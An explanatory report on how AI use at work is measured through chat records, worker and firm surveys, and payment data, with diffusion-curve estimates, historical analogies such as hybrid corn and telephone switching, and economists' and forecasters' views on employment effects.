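Researchers measure AI use at work from people's conversations with AI models, from surveys of workers and from surveys of firms. The figures differ widely, but they could all be accurate because the first method counts tasks, the second counts workers and the third counts firms. In customer service, Anthropic's records of Claude use imply that AI covers about 70 percent of the job, but only 30 percent of representatives in a US worker survey use AI at work. About a quarter of US firms, across all industries, report using it.

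### Observed exposure

In March 2026, Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory introduced observed exposure, a measure of how much AI is already used for the work it could speed up. It starts with the tasks of about 800 occupations in O*NET and the 2023 β ratings. A task counts as covered if its β rating is at least one half and enough people use Claude for it at work. Use that fully automates the task gets full weight, and augmentation gets half. Each occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the share of time workers spend on each.

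Suppose a customer service representative's job is 50 percent answering customers, 30 percent writing up the contacts, and 20 percent handling returned goods. Companies have Claude answer customers automatically, and representatives write up the contacts with Claude's help but handle returns without it. Automated work counts in full, assisted work counts half, and work done without Claude counts as zero, so observed exposure is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0, or 65 percent.

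In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, but observed exposure was only 33 percent. That figure may be higher or lower than the share of work that involves AI. It leaves out use of ChatGPT and Copilot, and it would reach only 47 percent if people used Claude for every feasible task but only as an assistant. However, a task can count as covered even when most programmers still do it by hand. The figure is also out of date, since Anthropic last updated its usage data on June 26, 2026, more than three months after the paper came out.

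One task in the gap between exposure and use is authorizing drug refills and giving prescription information to pharmacies. The 2023 ratings classify it as fully exposed, and Massenkoff and McCrory agreed that a language model could speed it up, but they found no sign of anyone using Claude for it. They suggested that legal limits, special software and the need for a person to check the result may delay the use of AI for such tasks.

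People mostly use Claude for tasks that the raters judged to be exposed. Tasks that a chatbot alone could speed up accounted for 68 percent of use, and tasks rated as unexposed for 3 percent. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75 percent, and data entry keyers had 67 percent. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards, were in occupations that scored zero because their tasks appeared too rarely in the records.

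Massenkoff and McCrory then compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers and those who scored zero. The gap between the two groups had hardly changed since ChatGPT's release, and the small change could have been chance. Their method could detect a difference of about 1 percentage point, so they could have missed a rise of half a point. Unemployment among the exposed workers was about 3 percent, and they would have noticed if it had doubled, as US unemployment did in the 2007–2009 recession.

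There was more sign of an effect on hiring. Each month, about 2 percent of workers aged 22 to 25 started a new job in an unexposed occupation, and this rate held steady. The rate for the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point. Its average since ChatGPT's release was 14 percent lower than in 2022, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Workers over 25 showed no such fall. Young people who were not hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found other work or returned to school, and many of them would not appear in the unemployment figures for exposed occupations. According to TechInformed, Anthropic had swapped the labels of the two groups in its chart of these results and corrected it on March 8.

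Observed exposure is also weakly correlated with the government's employment projections. For each additional 10 points of coverage, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projected job growth from 2024 to 2034 was 0.6 points lower. The 2023 ratings alone showed no such relationship. However, agreement with projections is weaker evidence than agreement with later changes in employment.

### What workers report

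Bick and colleagues asked workers about their AI use in an online survey designed to represent US adults aged 18 to 64. O*NET has roughly 2,000 work activities, too many to ask each person about, so the researchers asked for each worker's occupation and showed them its ten most important tasks. Workers picked the ones they did, 4.7 on average, and said which of those they regularly used generative AI for. Nearly 14,000 workers answered in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026.

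The share of workers using AI for their jobs rose from 33 percent in August 2024 to 45 percent in May 2026, according to Bick and colleagues, who call this use "widespread but shallow." In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but only about one occupation in six has an adoption rate above 70 percent. The highest rate for any single task was 61 percent, for reading documents to gather technical information. The average time users spent with AI at work stayed flat from late 2024, so most of the growth in use apparently came from new users.

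Most exposure scores explained between 5 and 53 percent of the variation in adoption across occupations, with the ability-based index by Felten and colleagues explaining the most. The exception was the 2018 machine-learning score by Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, which explained less than 1 percent. Among the 2023 scores, α explained 5 percent, β 40 percent and ζ 50 percent. α counts only what a chatbot could do alone, so its poor result is another reason to count in full the tasks that need extra software.

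The scores were much worse at predicting which individuals use AI. Even a worker's exact occupation explained less than 18 percent of the variation in use between individuals, and the ζ score explained about 8 percent.

The survey also gives a rough estimate of how much exposed work involves AI. Bick and colleagues used ζ to predict each task's adoption rate. The highest prediction they list is 27.8 percent, which eight tasks share, so it is presumably the prediction for a fully exposed task. On average, then, a little over a quarter of the workers who do such a task use AI for it. This corresponds roughly to w × a(t) in the calculation of labor saved, the share of exposed work for which AI is in use. It is probably too high as a share of hours, because a worker who uses AI for one paragraph of a report counts as using it for the report. But it could also be too low, because use has probably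 grown since the survey and workers may not notice AI built into other software.

Clerical occupations lag furthest behind their exposure scores. The table shows some of the largest gaps in both directions.

| Occupation | Adoption predicted from exposure | Actual adoption |
|---|---:|---:|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Bank tellers | 52% | 18% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
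| Data entry keyers | 56% | 27% |
| Special education teachers | 39% | 71% |
| Computer and office machine repairers | 36% | 76% |
| Construction equipment operators | 20% | 61% |

Some of these gaps may be due to chance. The researchers included occupations with as few as 20 respondents, and in a sample that small, a true rate of 40 percent can show up as 60 percent. The 61 percent for construction equipment operators is hard to believe without a larger sample. The clerical pattern is more convincing because it appears in many similar occupations.

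Data entry keyers and customer service representatives rank near the top on observed exposure but have low adoption in the survey. This is probably partly because companies can connect Claude directly to their own software, so that customers get answers without a representative. Anthropic's records include this traffic, and the economists cite it to explain why customer service ranks so high, but a survey of representatives cannot detect it. Worker surveys therefore measure augmentation well but can miss automation, which is more likely to cause displacement.

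### Why chat records misplace tasks

Chat records can be hard to match to O*NET tasks, because a task usually combines an activity with its purpose in a particular job, and a chat may show only the activity. Bick and colleagues give the example of an economics professor who asks AI to help analyze data. In O*NET, this is part of the professor's task of researching topics in their field, but a classifier without information about the user's job may assign the chat to "analyze data," a task that O*NET lists for other occupations.

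Generic tasks make up a large share of the chats. In OpenAI's data, more than 15 percent of messages count as editing written material, but only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. Most people edit as part of something else, such as preparing a legal document. The ten largest tasks account for 46 to 61 percent of use in the chat records, compared with 22 percent in the worker survey.

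Even perfect classification would not turn chat counts into adoption rates. The number of chats about a task is

people who do the task × share who use AI for it × chats per user

Suppose equal numbers of people write code and write letters, and half of each group uses AI. If each coder who uses AI has 20 chats a week and each letter writer who uses it has two, coding will account for 91 percent of the chats, even though both groups adopted AI at the same rate. Companies also count usage differently. OpenAI classifies each message, while Anthropic classifies each conversation, which may contain dozens of messages.

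Bick and colleagues compared each task group's share of AI use across sources, for 332 groups. The correlations between sources were all below 0.4, although the rankings of the groups were more similar.

| Sources compared | Correlation of shares | Correlation of rankings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Worker survey and ChatGPT | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Worker survey and Claude | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Worker survey and Copilot | 0.10 | 0.35 |
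| ChatGPT and Claude | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| ChatGPT and Copilot | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Claude and Copilot | 0.08 | 0.62 |

The low figures in the middle column come largely from a few catch-all tasks. In each comparison between the survey and a chat source, one group of tasks accounts for at least half of the disagreement, measured by squared differences. The sources agree moderately well on which tasks people use AI for most, but not on how much they use it for each. The dates also differ, because the Claude data here come from a March 2025 release.

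The people who use a particular AI model also differ from the workforce. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of business use, but only 3.4 percent of US employment. Food preparation workers make up 8.8 percent of employment and account for 0.7 percent of conversations. A measure based on Claude use therefore partly reflects who has chosen Claude.

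The choice of usage data affects conclusions about jobs. Yin and Ogut rebuilt observed exposure with usage data from different sources. When they switched from consumer to business use of Claude, the estimated effect of exposure on employment changed sign in every release that reported both. When they adjusted for the difference between Claude's users and the workforce, the relationship between observed exposure and the government's job projections shrank by 45 percent. The adjustment corrects for differences in Claude use between occupations, but not between workers in the same occupation.

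### What firms report

The U.S. Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025, according to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*. On November 17, 2025, the Bureau broadened the question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18 percent.

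Businesses did not suddenly adopt AI that month. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's finding from interviews that some respondents did not think of their business as producing goods or services. Others first answered no, then described using AI for hiring or accounting. The new question is better, but its results cannot be combined with earlier ones into a single trend.

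Under the new wording, AI use rose fairly steadily, from 17.3 percent in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6 percent in the two weeks to October 4, 2026, according to Census data compiled in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The Bureau then changed the question again. Because of an executive order, it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI," with a note that this used to be called artificial intelligence (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The latest figure, for the two weeks to November 1, is 25.0 percent. The new term does not seem to have changed the total much, though two surveys are too few to be sure.

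Large firms are the most likely to use AI. Willison averaged the last six surveys before the second change in wording:

| Employees | Firms using AI |
|---|---:|
| 250 or more | 40.7% |
| 100 to 249 | 33.5% |
| 50 to 99 | 27.9% |
| 20 to 49 | 23.8% |
| 10 to 19 | 22.1% |
| 5 to 9 | 21.1% |
| 1 to 4 | 23.3% |

AI use varies at least as much by industry as by firm size. In spring 2026, nearly 40 percent of information businesses used AI, compared with about 14 percent of retailers, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

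Most US employers are very small, so the overall rate mainly reflects firms with few workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a longer Census questionnaire from the winter of 2025–26 and found that 18 percent of firms used AI, but those firms had 32 percent of employees. Use within those firms was also limited, with 57 percent using AI in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. About two-thirds of them used it only for augmentation, and only 2 percent of firms reported that AI had reduced employment.

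More firms reported AI use when the questionnaire asked about workers instead of the business. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23 percent of firms, which had 41 percent of all employees. Some of these workers must have used AI without their firm having formally adopted it. Even the 41 percent may be too low. It includes employees of those firms who don't use AI, yet 45 percent of all workers said in May 2026 that they used it. Part of the difference is due to the later date and the different samples, but some managers probably do not know what their staff use.

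Payment records give a much higher figure. Ramp, which provides company credit cards and spending software, checks which of its customers pay AI companies. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half did by September 2026. It refers to all businesses, but the data cover only Ramp's customers, which are probably more inclined than most businesses to buy new software.

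The two sources also use different evidence. Ramp uses payment data, while the Census Bureau surveys firms. Ramp counts a whole firm if one employee bought a subscription, even if nobody used it in the last two weeks. The person who answers the Census survey may not know about that subscription. But payment data miss free chatbots and AI features in other software, which should lower Ramp's figure. Neither source shows how much work involves AI.

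Ramp argues that the old Census question caused a serious undercount, and the Bureau's interviews support this. But the broader question raised the Census figure by about 8 points, which closed less than a quarter of the gap with Ramp's own figure of 46.6 percent for December 2025. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from differences between the firms in the two datasets.

The figure is higher still in a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69 percent of their firms actively used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week.

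### From occasional use to work handed over

Setting up an AI agent to do a recurring job is better evidence that someone has handed over the work than asking a chatbot for help, which takes less effort and may happen only once. For *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for files that people had written to tell AI agents how to do particular jobs. They had about 888,000 files after removing duplicates, files unrelated to work and those with descriptions too short to use.

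They used a language model to measure how closely each file's description matched the O*NET tasks, then averaged the results for each occupation. The resulting index compares occupations but does not measure the share of their work that AI does.

The index matched scores of what AI can do more closely than it matched observed exposure. Lee and colleagues suggest that people try a chatbot on almost anything because it takes little effort, but go to the trouble of building an agent only where AI is reliable. Delegation rose with pay among occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, and fell with pay among those that require at least a master's degree. The better-paid workers in the second group may do work that is hard to describe in advance, or they may have more freedom to decide whether to write it down for a machine.

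The same pattern appeared in files from a separate marketplace for agent instructions. Both sources are seriously limited, because the people who publish such files are mostly early adopters with technical skills, and the files do not show who uses them. A programmer could write instructions for bookkeeping that no bookkeeper runs. The study is good evidence of which kinds of work people are trying to hand over to AI, but it does not reliably show how much they have handed over.

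*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the AI agents that Anthropic's staff used interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so staff built tools to monitor the agents instead. Anthropic is not a typical employer because it develops AI, but its experience suggests that the need to check AI's work can limit how much people delegate, even when they have leading models and strong reasons to use them.

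### Why people do exposed tasks without AI

Bick and colleagues describe the decision to use AI with a simple condition. Worker i uses AI for task t if

g(t) > μ(t) + ξ(i) + ε(i,t)

Here g is the productivity gain, μ measures the obstacles to using AI that everyone who does the task faces, ξ measures the obstacles that a particular worker faces on every task, and ε is whatever remains. For example, a privacy rule raises μ and a lack of computer skills raises ξ. An exposure score estimates only g, so it can be correct even if hardly anyone uses AI for the task.

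Law and liability probably raise μ most in health care. Only 5 percent of the workers who prescribe treatments use AI for it, compared with the 26 percent that exposure would predict. Among workers who prepare medical documents, 15 percent use AI for it, compared with a predicted 28 percent. A doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it even if AI drafted it. But legal constraints don't limit AI use for every task in a regulated field. Half of the workers who research laws and precedents use AI for that, far more than predicted, perhaps because a lawyer can check a source before relying on it.

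Lack of access to data is a separate obstacle. Exposure predicts that 28 percent of workers who estimate project costs would use AI for that task, but only 11 percent do. A chatbot cannot make a good estimate without the firm's past prices and wages, and connecting it to those records requires permission and often new software. Medical secretaries face both this problem and the legal one, because most of what they handle is confidential.

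Whether someone uses AI for a task depends more on the worker than on the task. The task alone explains about 11 percent of the variation in whether workers use AI, while the task and the worker together explain 44 percent. Age, education, race and sex account for very little of the increase. The rest could reflect skills, habits, attitudes or the employer. For example, someone whose firm bans AI will report no use for any task.

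Experience with AI seems to be one reason some workers use it for more tasks. Workers who had used AI for at least six months used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in the same occupation. Enthusiasts start earlier, though, so their enthusiasm could explain the difference. Bick and colleagues also compared workers by the average adoption rate of their other tasks, calculated from the answers of everyone else who does those tasks. By this comparison, a 10-point increase in a worker's use of AI for other tasks went with an increase of 5 to 7 points for the task in question. This supports the idea that learning leads workers to use AI more widely, provided that workers keener on AI do not choose jobs with more high-adoption tasks. The researchers could control only for broad occupational groups, because people in the same detailed occupation do much the same tasks.

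Autonomy may explain why workers in some jobs use AI more than predicted. Chief executives, special education teachers and repairers can often decide how to do their work, and they benefit if they finish sooner. Receptionists and tellers usually follow set procedures on systems that someone else chose. This explanation is plausible, but Bick and colleagues proposed it after seeing which occupations stood out, and they did not measure autonomy.

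Limits on clerical workers' use of AI don't protect their jobs from it. An employer that bans receptionists from pasting patients' details into a chatbot can still buy an approved system that answers the phone and books appointments.

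## How long does it take for use to catch up with capability?

People rarely take up a new technology at a steady rate. A few try it early, others follow once they see that it works, and growth slows when only the reluctant and those with little use for it remain. The share of users over time therefore follows an S-shaped curve. If US firms' use of AI follows such a curve, half of them will be using it around the start of 2029. This estimate could easily be off by a year or more, and it is a poor guide to when jobs will change.

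### Fitting the curve to US firms

The usual formula for an S-shaped curve is the logistic:

P(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−b(t − m)))

P(t) is the share of possible users who have the technology at time t. K is the ceiling, the share who will ever use it. m is the date when use reaches half the ceiling, and b sets how steep the curve is. Growth is b × P × (1 − P/K). It is fastest at the midpoint, when many people remain to be persuaded and they have many users to learn from.

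Two of the Census readings compiled by Kent Applied are enough to fix the curve: 17.3 percent of firms on November 16, 2025, and 24.6 percent on October 4, 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau itself reported a range of 17 to 20 percent between December and early May, which fits the same series. If every firm will eventually use AI, K is 1 and the formula becomes

ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = b × (t − m)

The left side rose from −1.565 in November to −1.120 in October. That is an increase of 0.445 in 322 days, or 0.88 years, so b is about 0.504 a year. The left side is zero when half of firms use AI. At the same pace, it reaches zero after another 1.120 ÷ 0.504, or 2.2 years, in late December 2028. The same curve reaches 38 percent of firms at the end of 2027 and 90 percent in 2033.

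Using only two readings makes little difference here. A straight line through all 24 readings between those dates, converted in the same way, reaches half of firms in early February 2029. The survey's older, narrower question gives a similar steepness. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that adoption on that definition grew 68 percent in the year to September 2025. A rise from about 6 to about 10 percent corresponds to a b of roughly 0.56.

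### How far the date can move

Use grew much faster in the second half of the period than in the first, so the estimate of how long it will take to catch up with capability depends on which months are included in the fit. It also depends on the maximum level that use will reach, which nobody knows.

| Readings used | Ceiling | Half of firms use AI by |
|---|---:|---|
| November 2025 and October 2026 | 100% | December 2028 |
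| All 24 readings | 100% | February 2029 |
| November 2025 and May 2026 | 100% | October 2030 |
| May and October 2026 | 100% | May 2028 |
| November 2025 and October 2026 | 60% | December 2029 |

With a ceiling of 50 percent, the curve would approach half of firms but never reach it. Small errors in the data also affect the estimated dates. The Bureau's article gives 19.8 percent for May 3, while Kent Applied's table has 19.5, and using the Bureau's figure would move the third date in the table from October to March 2030. The share also dropped from 18.9 to 17.5 percent between two surveys in early 2026 and was back at 18.9 a month later. A drop of that size at the end of the series would have delayed the estimated date by more than five months.

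The same problem arises with wind and solar power. Boie (2016), in *Determinants for the Market Diffusion of Renewable Energy Technologies*, fitted a logistic curve to German wind power and re-estimated its growth parameter as the fitting period lengthened. Boie then built a model in which growth depends on the conditions developers face, such as revenue risk, grid access and permits. That is sensible, because a curve fitted to Spain's boom years could not have predicted what happened after its government stopped subsidizing new projects in 2012. Within two years, developers were building almost no wind farms there.

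The choice of firms and the definition of use matter even more. Large firms are further along. According to Willison, the share of firms with at least 250 employees that use AI rose from around 30 percent in February 2026 to around 40 percent in October, and at that pace it would reach 50 percent in spring 2027. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports 55.9 percent for Ramp's customers in September, based on payment data, and nearly 90 percent for a McKinsey survey in which many respondents work at very large companies.

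None of these curves measures a(t), the adoption term in the calculation of labor saved. a(t) could still be small even when every firm has at least one subscription.

Firms have become much better at predicting their AI use over the next six months. TechInformed describes research by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared firms' expectations with what happened six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14 percent. By the end of 2025, just over 20 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were. Accuracy over six months gives some reason to trust firms' expectations for 2027, but very little reason to trust them for 2029.

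### Corn, motors and switchboards

The economist Zvi Griliches made the logistic curve a standard tool for studying adoption by applying it to hybrid corn. Hybrid seed gave farmers higher yields, but they had to buy it new every year. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), Griliches fitted a separate curve for each state and for smaller districts, which reduced the differences between places to three numbers: when adoption began, how fast it rose, and the level at which it stopped.

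Once good hybrid seed was on sale, Iowa's farmers switched quickly. Hybrids went from about 10 percent of the state's corn acreage in 1936 to about 90 percent four years later. On the curve fitted above, US firms would take almost nine years to go from 10 to 90 percent AI use. But in parts of Alabama and Georgia, hybrids did not reach even 10 percent of corn acreage until after 1948, partly because suitable seed arrived later. A hybrid bred for Iowa did badly in Alabama, and seed companies developed varieties first for the places where they expected to sell the most. Griliches found that how fast hybrids spread, and the share at which they levelled off, depended at least partly on how much farmers gained by switching.

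For some exposed work, no suitable product exists yet, just as Alabama's farmers once had no hybrid corn bred for their area. A general chatbot exists, but nobody has yet adapted it to a pharmacy's records or a small insurer's claims system, and software companies will probably start with the largest markets. Once such products arrive, use may rise steeply.

| Technology | Early use | Passed half | Measured by |
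|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn in Iowa | 1924, on trial | About 1938 | Acres planted |
| Electric motors in US factories | 1880s | About 1920 | Mechanical power |
| Automatic telephone switching in the US | 1892 | By 1940 | Telephones served |

All three measures track how much of the work the new technology did. A farmer who planted one row of hybrid corn added only that row to the total, but the Census figures count a firm that tries AI once the same as a firm that depends on it. AI therefore isn't necessarily spreading twice as fast as hybrid corn did, even though the fitted curve reaches half of firms about six years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

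Factories took about four decades to switch to electric power, as the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Edison opened a generating station in New York in 1882, but at the turn of the century electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. At first, many owners who bought an electric motor put it where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts, so they gained little beyond some fuel savings.

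The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then place machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft, put up lighter single-story buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. These changes often required a new factory, and few owners would scrap a sound old one. Productivity growth did not pick up until the 1920s, when productivity grew faster than in the previous decade in 13 of the 14 major branches of manufacturing.

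Automatic telephone switching is the closest of these cases to AI at work, because it replaced a single occupation. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied it in *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation*. Operators, who connected calls by hand, once made up more than half of AT&T's workforce. Inventors had built automatic switches by the 1890s, but AT&T began installing them on a large scale only around 1920 and did not close its last manual exchange until 1978. The switchboard was tied to nearly everything else the company did, including billing, telephone numbers and the equipment in customers' homes, so all of that had to change as well. Automatic switching also paid off only in larger markets at first, much as the AI system is worth buying for a firm that gets a million questions a year but not for one that gets 10,000.

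The change was slow nationally, but a city's exchange typically switched over in a single night. In a companion paper, *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross found that the switch eliminated most of the city's operator jobs for young women. National adoption can therefore be gradual over decades even when each employer changes almost at once.

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn examined 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, on average. The lag was shorter for newer technologies. It should be shorter still for AI, since anyone with an internet connection and permission to use a new model can do so on the day of its release. The average is therefore a poor guide to when countries begin using AI, and it does not measure how long a technology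 takes to change most workplaces after it arrives.

Aleh Cherp and colleagues (2021) fitted growth curves to wind and solar power country by country. Annual growth rose at first and then leveled off at a maximum, typically 0.8 percent of a country's electricity supply for onshore wind and 0.6 percent for solar. At 0.8 points a year, wind would need 50 years to go from 10 to 50 percent of supply. Countries that started later moved through the early stages faster but did not reach a higher maximum. Global solar construction still exceeded forecasts, partly because more countries started building it. Total use of AI could likewise grow very fast while any one industry changes more slowly.

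### Why the gains come after the purchase

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the pattern seen in the electrified factories the productivity J-curve. A general-purpose technology requires other investments, such as new procedures, training and redesigned jobs. Firms spend staff time on these, but national accounts mostly don't record the result as an investment. Measured productivity can therefore dip or stall early on and later rise more than actual productivity does.

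Suppose 100 customer service representatives answer 100,000 questions a month. Their employer assigns ten of them to rewrite the company's procedures so that an AI system can follow them, and the other 90 answer 90,000. Measured productivity falls 10 percent, although the company is building something useful. When the ten return and the system is running, the 100 representatives answer 120,000 questions. Measured productivity has risen 33 percent since the reorganization, but only 20 percent from its original level. The employer may need more staff while the reorganization lasts.

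Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that US productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9 percent higher than the official level if the accounts had included the intangible investments that went with computer hardware and software.

Most firms that use AI have not begun to reorganize. According to Tabarrok, 64 percent of adopters told the Census Bureau that they had changed nothing in order to use it, while 15 percent had trained existing staff and another 15 percent had built new workflows. The larger effects may still be to come, if these firms are like the factory owners who replaced the steam engine with a motor and left the belts in place. But many of the firms use AI mainly to write emails and documents, and a firm can get most of the benefit of better emails without redesigning anything.

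AI has taken over employees' tasks at only about a tenth of the firms that have adopted it, but there are signs of deeper use at those firms. The share of them reporting that it had taken over "a large number" of tasks rose from 2.4 to 7.1 percent in two years, and the share reporting a moderate number rose from 13 to 22 percent.

### Will AI have to wait for organizations?

Some researchers expect AI to repeat much of this history. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI, like electricity and the internet, may be transformative but depends on people and institutions that change slowly. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the adoption of those products. In safety-critical work, they argue, adoption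 lags decades behind invention.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view does not depend on AI being weak. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, they wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that anyone who came to agree with them because of the disappointment might have misunderstood their argument. By the same reasoning, an excellent model does not refute it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position this November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they expect the pace of its effects to depend on how quickly people and organizations change. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but a new drug still has to go through clinical trials that take years. Kapoor and colleagues do not regard every such delay as justified or fixed, and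 they want to know which ones institutions could safely shorten.

They also see a widening gap between what AI can do when success is easy to verify and what it can do on open-ended work. In their own tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. This result is relevant to jobs that combine many loosely defined tasks, but it concerns research papers and could soon be out of date.

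The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, expects capability to advance so fast that past lags in adoption may be a poor guide. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) relies heavily on an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR put Anthropic's current AI progress at about twice the historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If AI improves AI research, better models arrive sooner and speed up the research further.

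Lifland and colleagues now think that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work.

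These forecasts change quickly. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The group has both overestimated and underestimated progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable targets had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75 percent. Then METR's estimate came in higher than they expected. Even with its most aggressive settings, their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large an acceleration by November. The simple extrapolations behind the new forecast range from mid-2027 to mid-2028, so it is not safe to assume a date in either 2027 or the 2030s.

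The forecast for 2028 is about capability. In this terminology, Lifland and colleagues give roughly even odds that nearly all office work will be fully exposed within 13 months, which would also bring the potential saving per task close to 100 percent. Their forecast does not cover how much of the work employers will have handed over to AI by then.

AI that can fill a whole role might shorten that wait. Factory owners had to rebuild their plants to get the full benefit of electric motors, but an AI worker could use the same email, software and instructions as the person it replaced. It could also help write new procedures and connect old systems. AT&T's experience is a reason for some caution, because automatic switches could connect calls long before the rest of the company was ready for them. Law and liability would also remain obstacles. A hospital whose AI outperformed every doctor would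 still need someone to authorize prescriptions until legislators changed the rules.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. That window runs from mid-2026 to mid-2030, so modest unemployment in 2028 would not yet disprove his prediction.

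Kapoor and colleagues give no figure for 2028, but their view implies that most organizations will still be learning to use AI then, and that effects on employment will be much smaller than the technology would permit. They and the AI Futures Project could both be right if AI can do nearly all office work at the start of 2028 but employers use it for only a small part of that work.

### What economists expect

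In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI specialists, people with strong forecasting records and members of the public to predict AI's capabilities in 2030 and, separately, the economy in 2030 and 2050. The researchers described slow, moderate and rapid progress, and counted an ability as achieved only if AI had it as cheaply and reliably as a person.

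The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarizes forecasts by 69 economists. Their overall forecasts for the economy stayed close to existing trends, and one reason they gave was that electricity, cars and personal computers had taken decades to raise productivity. On average, they gave a 47 percent chance to moderate AI progress and a 14 percent chance to a rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses all customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers, and robots can help in any home or factory.

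Even assuming rapid progress, the median economist expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall only from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 59.1 percent in 2030, and to 55 percent in 2050. The economists attributed about half of the decline by 2050, or some 10 million jobs, to AI. They forecast 6 percent unemployment in this scenario, well below the range Amodei gave.

The survey closed in February 2026, before METR's estimate, and the economists might now consider rapid progress more likely. They might still not be much closer to agreement. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected highly capable AI to affect it differently, and less because they disagreed about how soon such AI would exist.

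Company executives expect an even smaller change. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives predicted that AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent over three years and cut employment by 0.7 percent. Employees expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

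## Did earlier scores predict which jobs would shrink?

It is too early to check forecasts for 2030, but researchers were rating jobs for their risk of being automated or moved abroad long before ChatGPT, and those ratings can be checked. In the years after the best-known automation ratings appeared, employment grew more slowly in high-risk jobs than in others. It still grew, so the ratings would have been badly wrong as a count of jobs about to disappear.

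A score can rank jobs correctly and still imply the wrong number of job losses or the wrong date for them. Suppose a score puts cashiers at 90 percent and nurses at 10 percent, and employment then grows 2 percent for cashiers and 20 percent for nurses. The ranking was right, but anyone who expected nine in ten cashier jobs to disappear overestimated the losses. If those jobs do disappear, but not until 2045, a cashier who retrained in 2015 because of the score did so 30 years before it was necessary.

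### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 percent

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that about 47 percent of US employment was at risk from computers and robots. They chose the 70 occupations they felt surest about from 702 in O*NET. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they labeled an occupation 1 if they judged that state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. The 37 occupations labeled 1 included accountants, taxi drivers and dishwashers, while surgeons, clergy and waiters were labeled 0.

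A statistical classifier extended these labels to the other 632 occupations. It used nine O*NET ratings of things that Frey and Osborne expected machines to find difficult, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. From the 70 labeled examples, the classifier learned which combinations of ratings went with a 1. It then gave every occupation a number, f, and converted it to a probability:

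P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−f))

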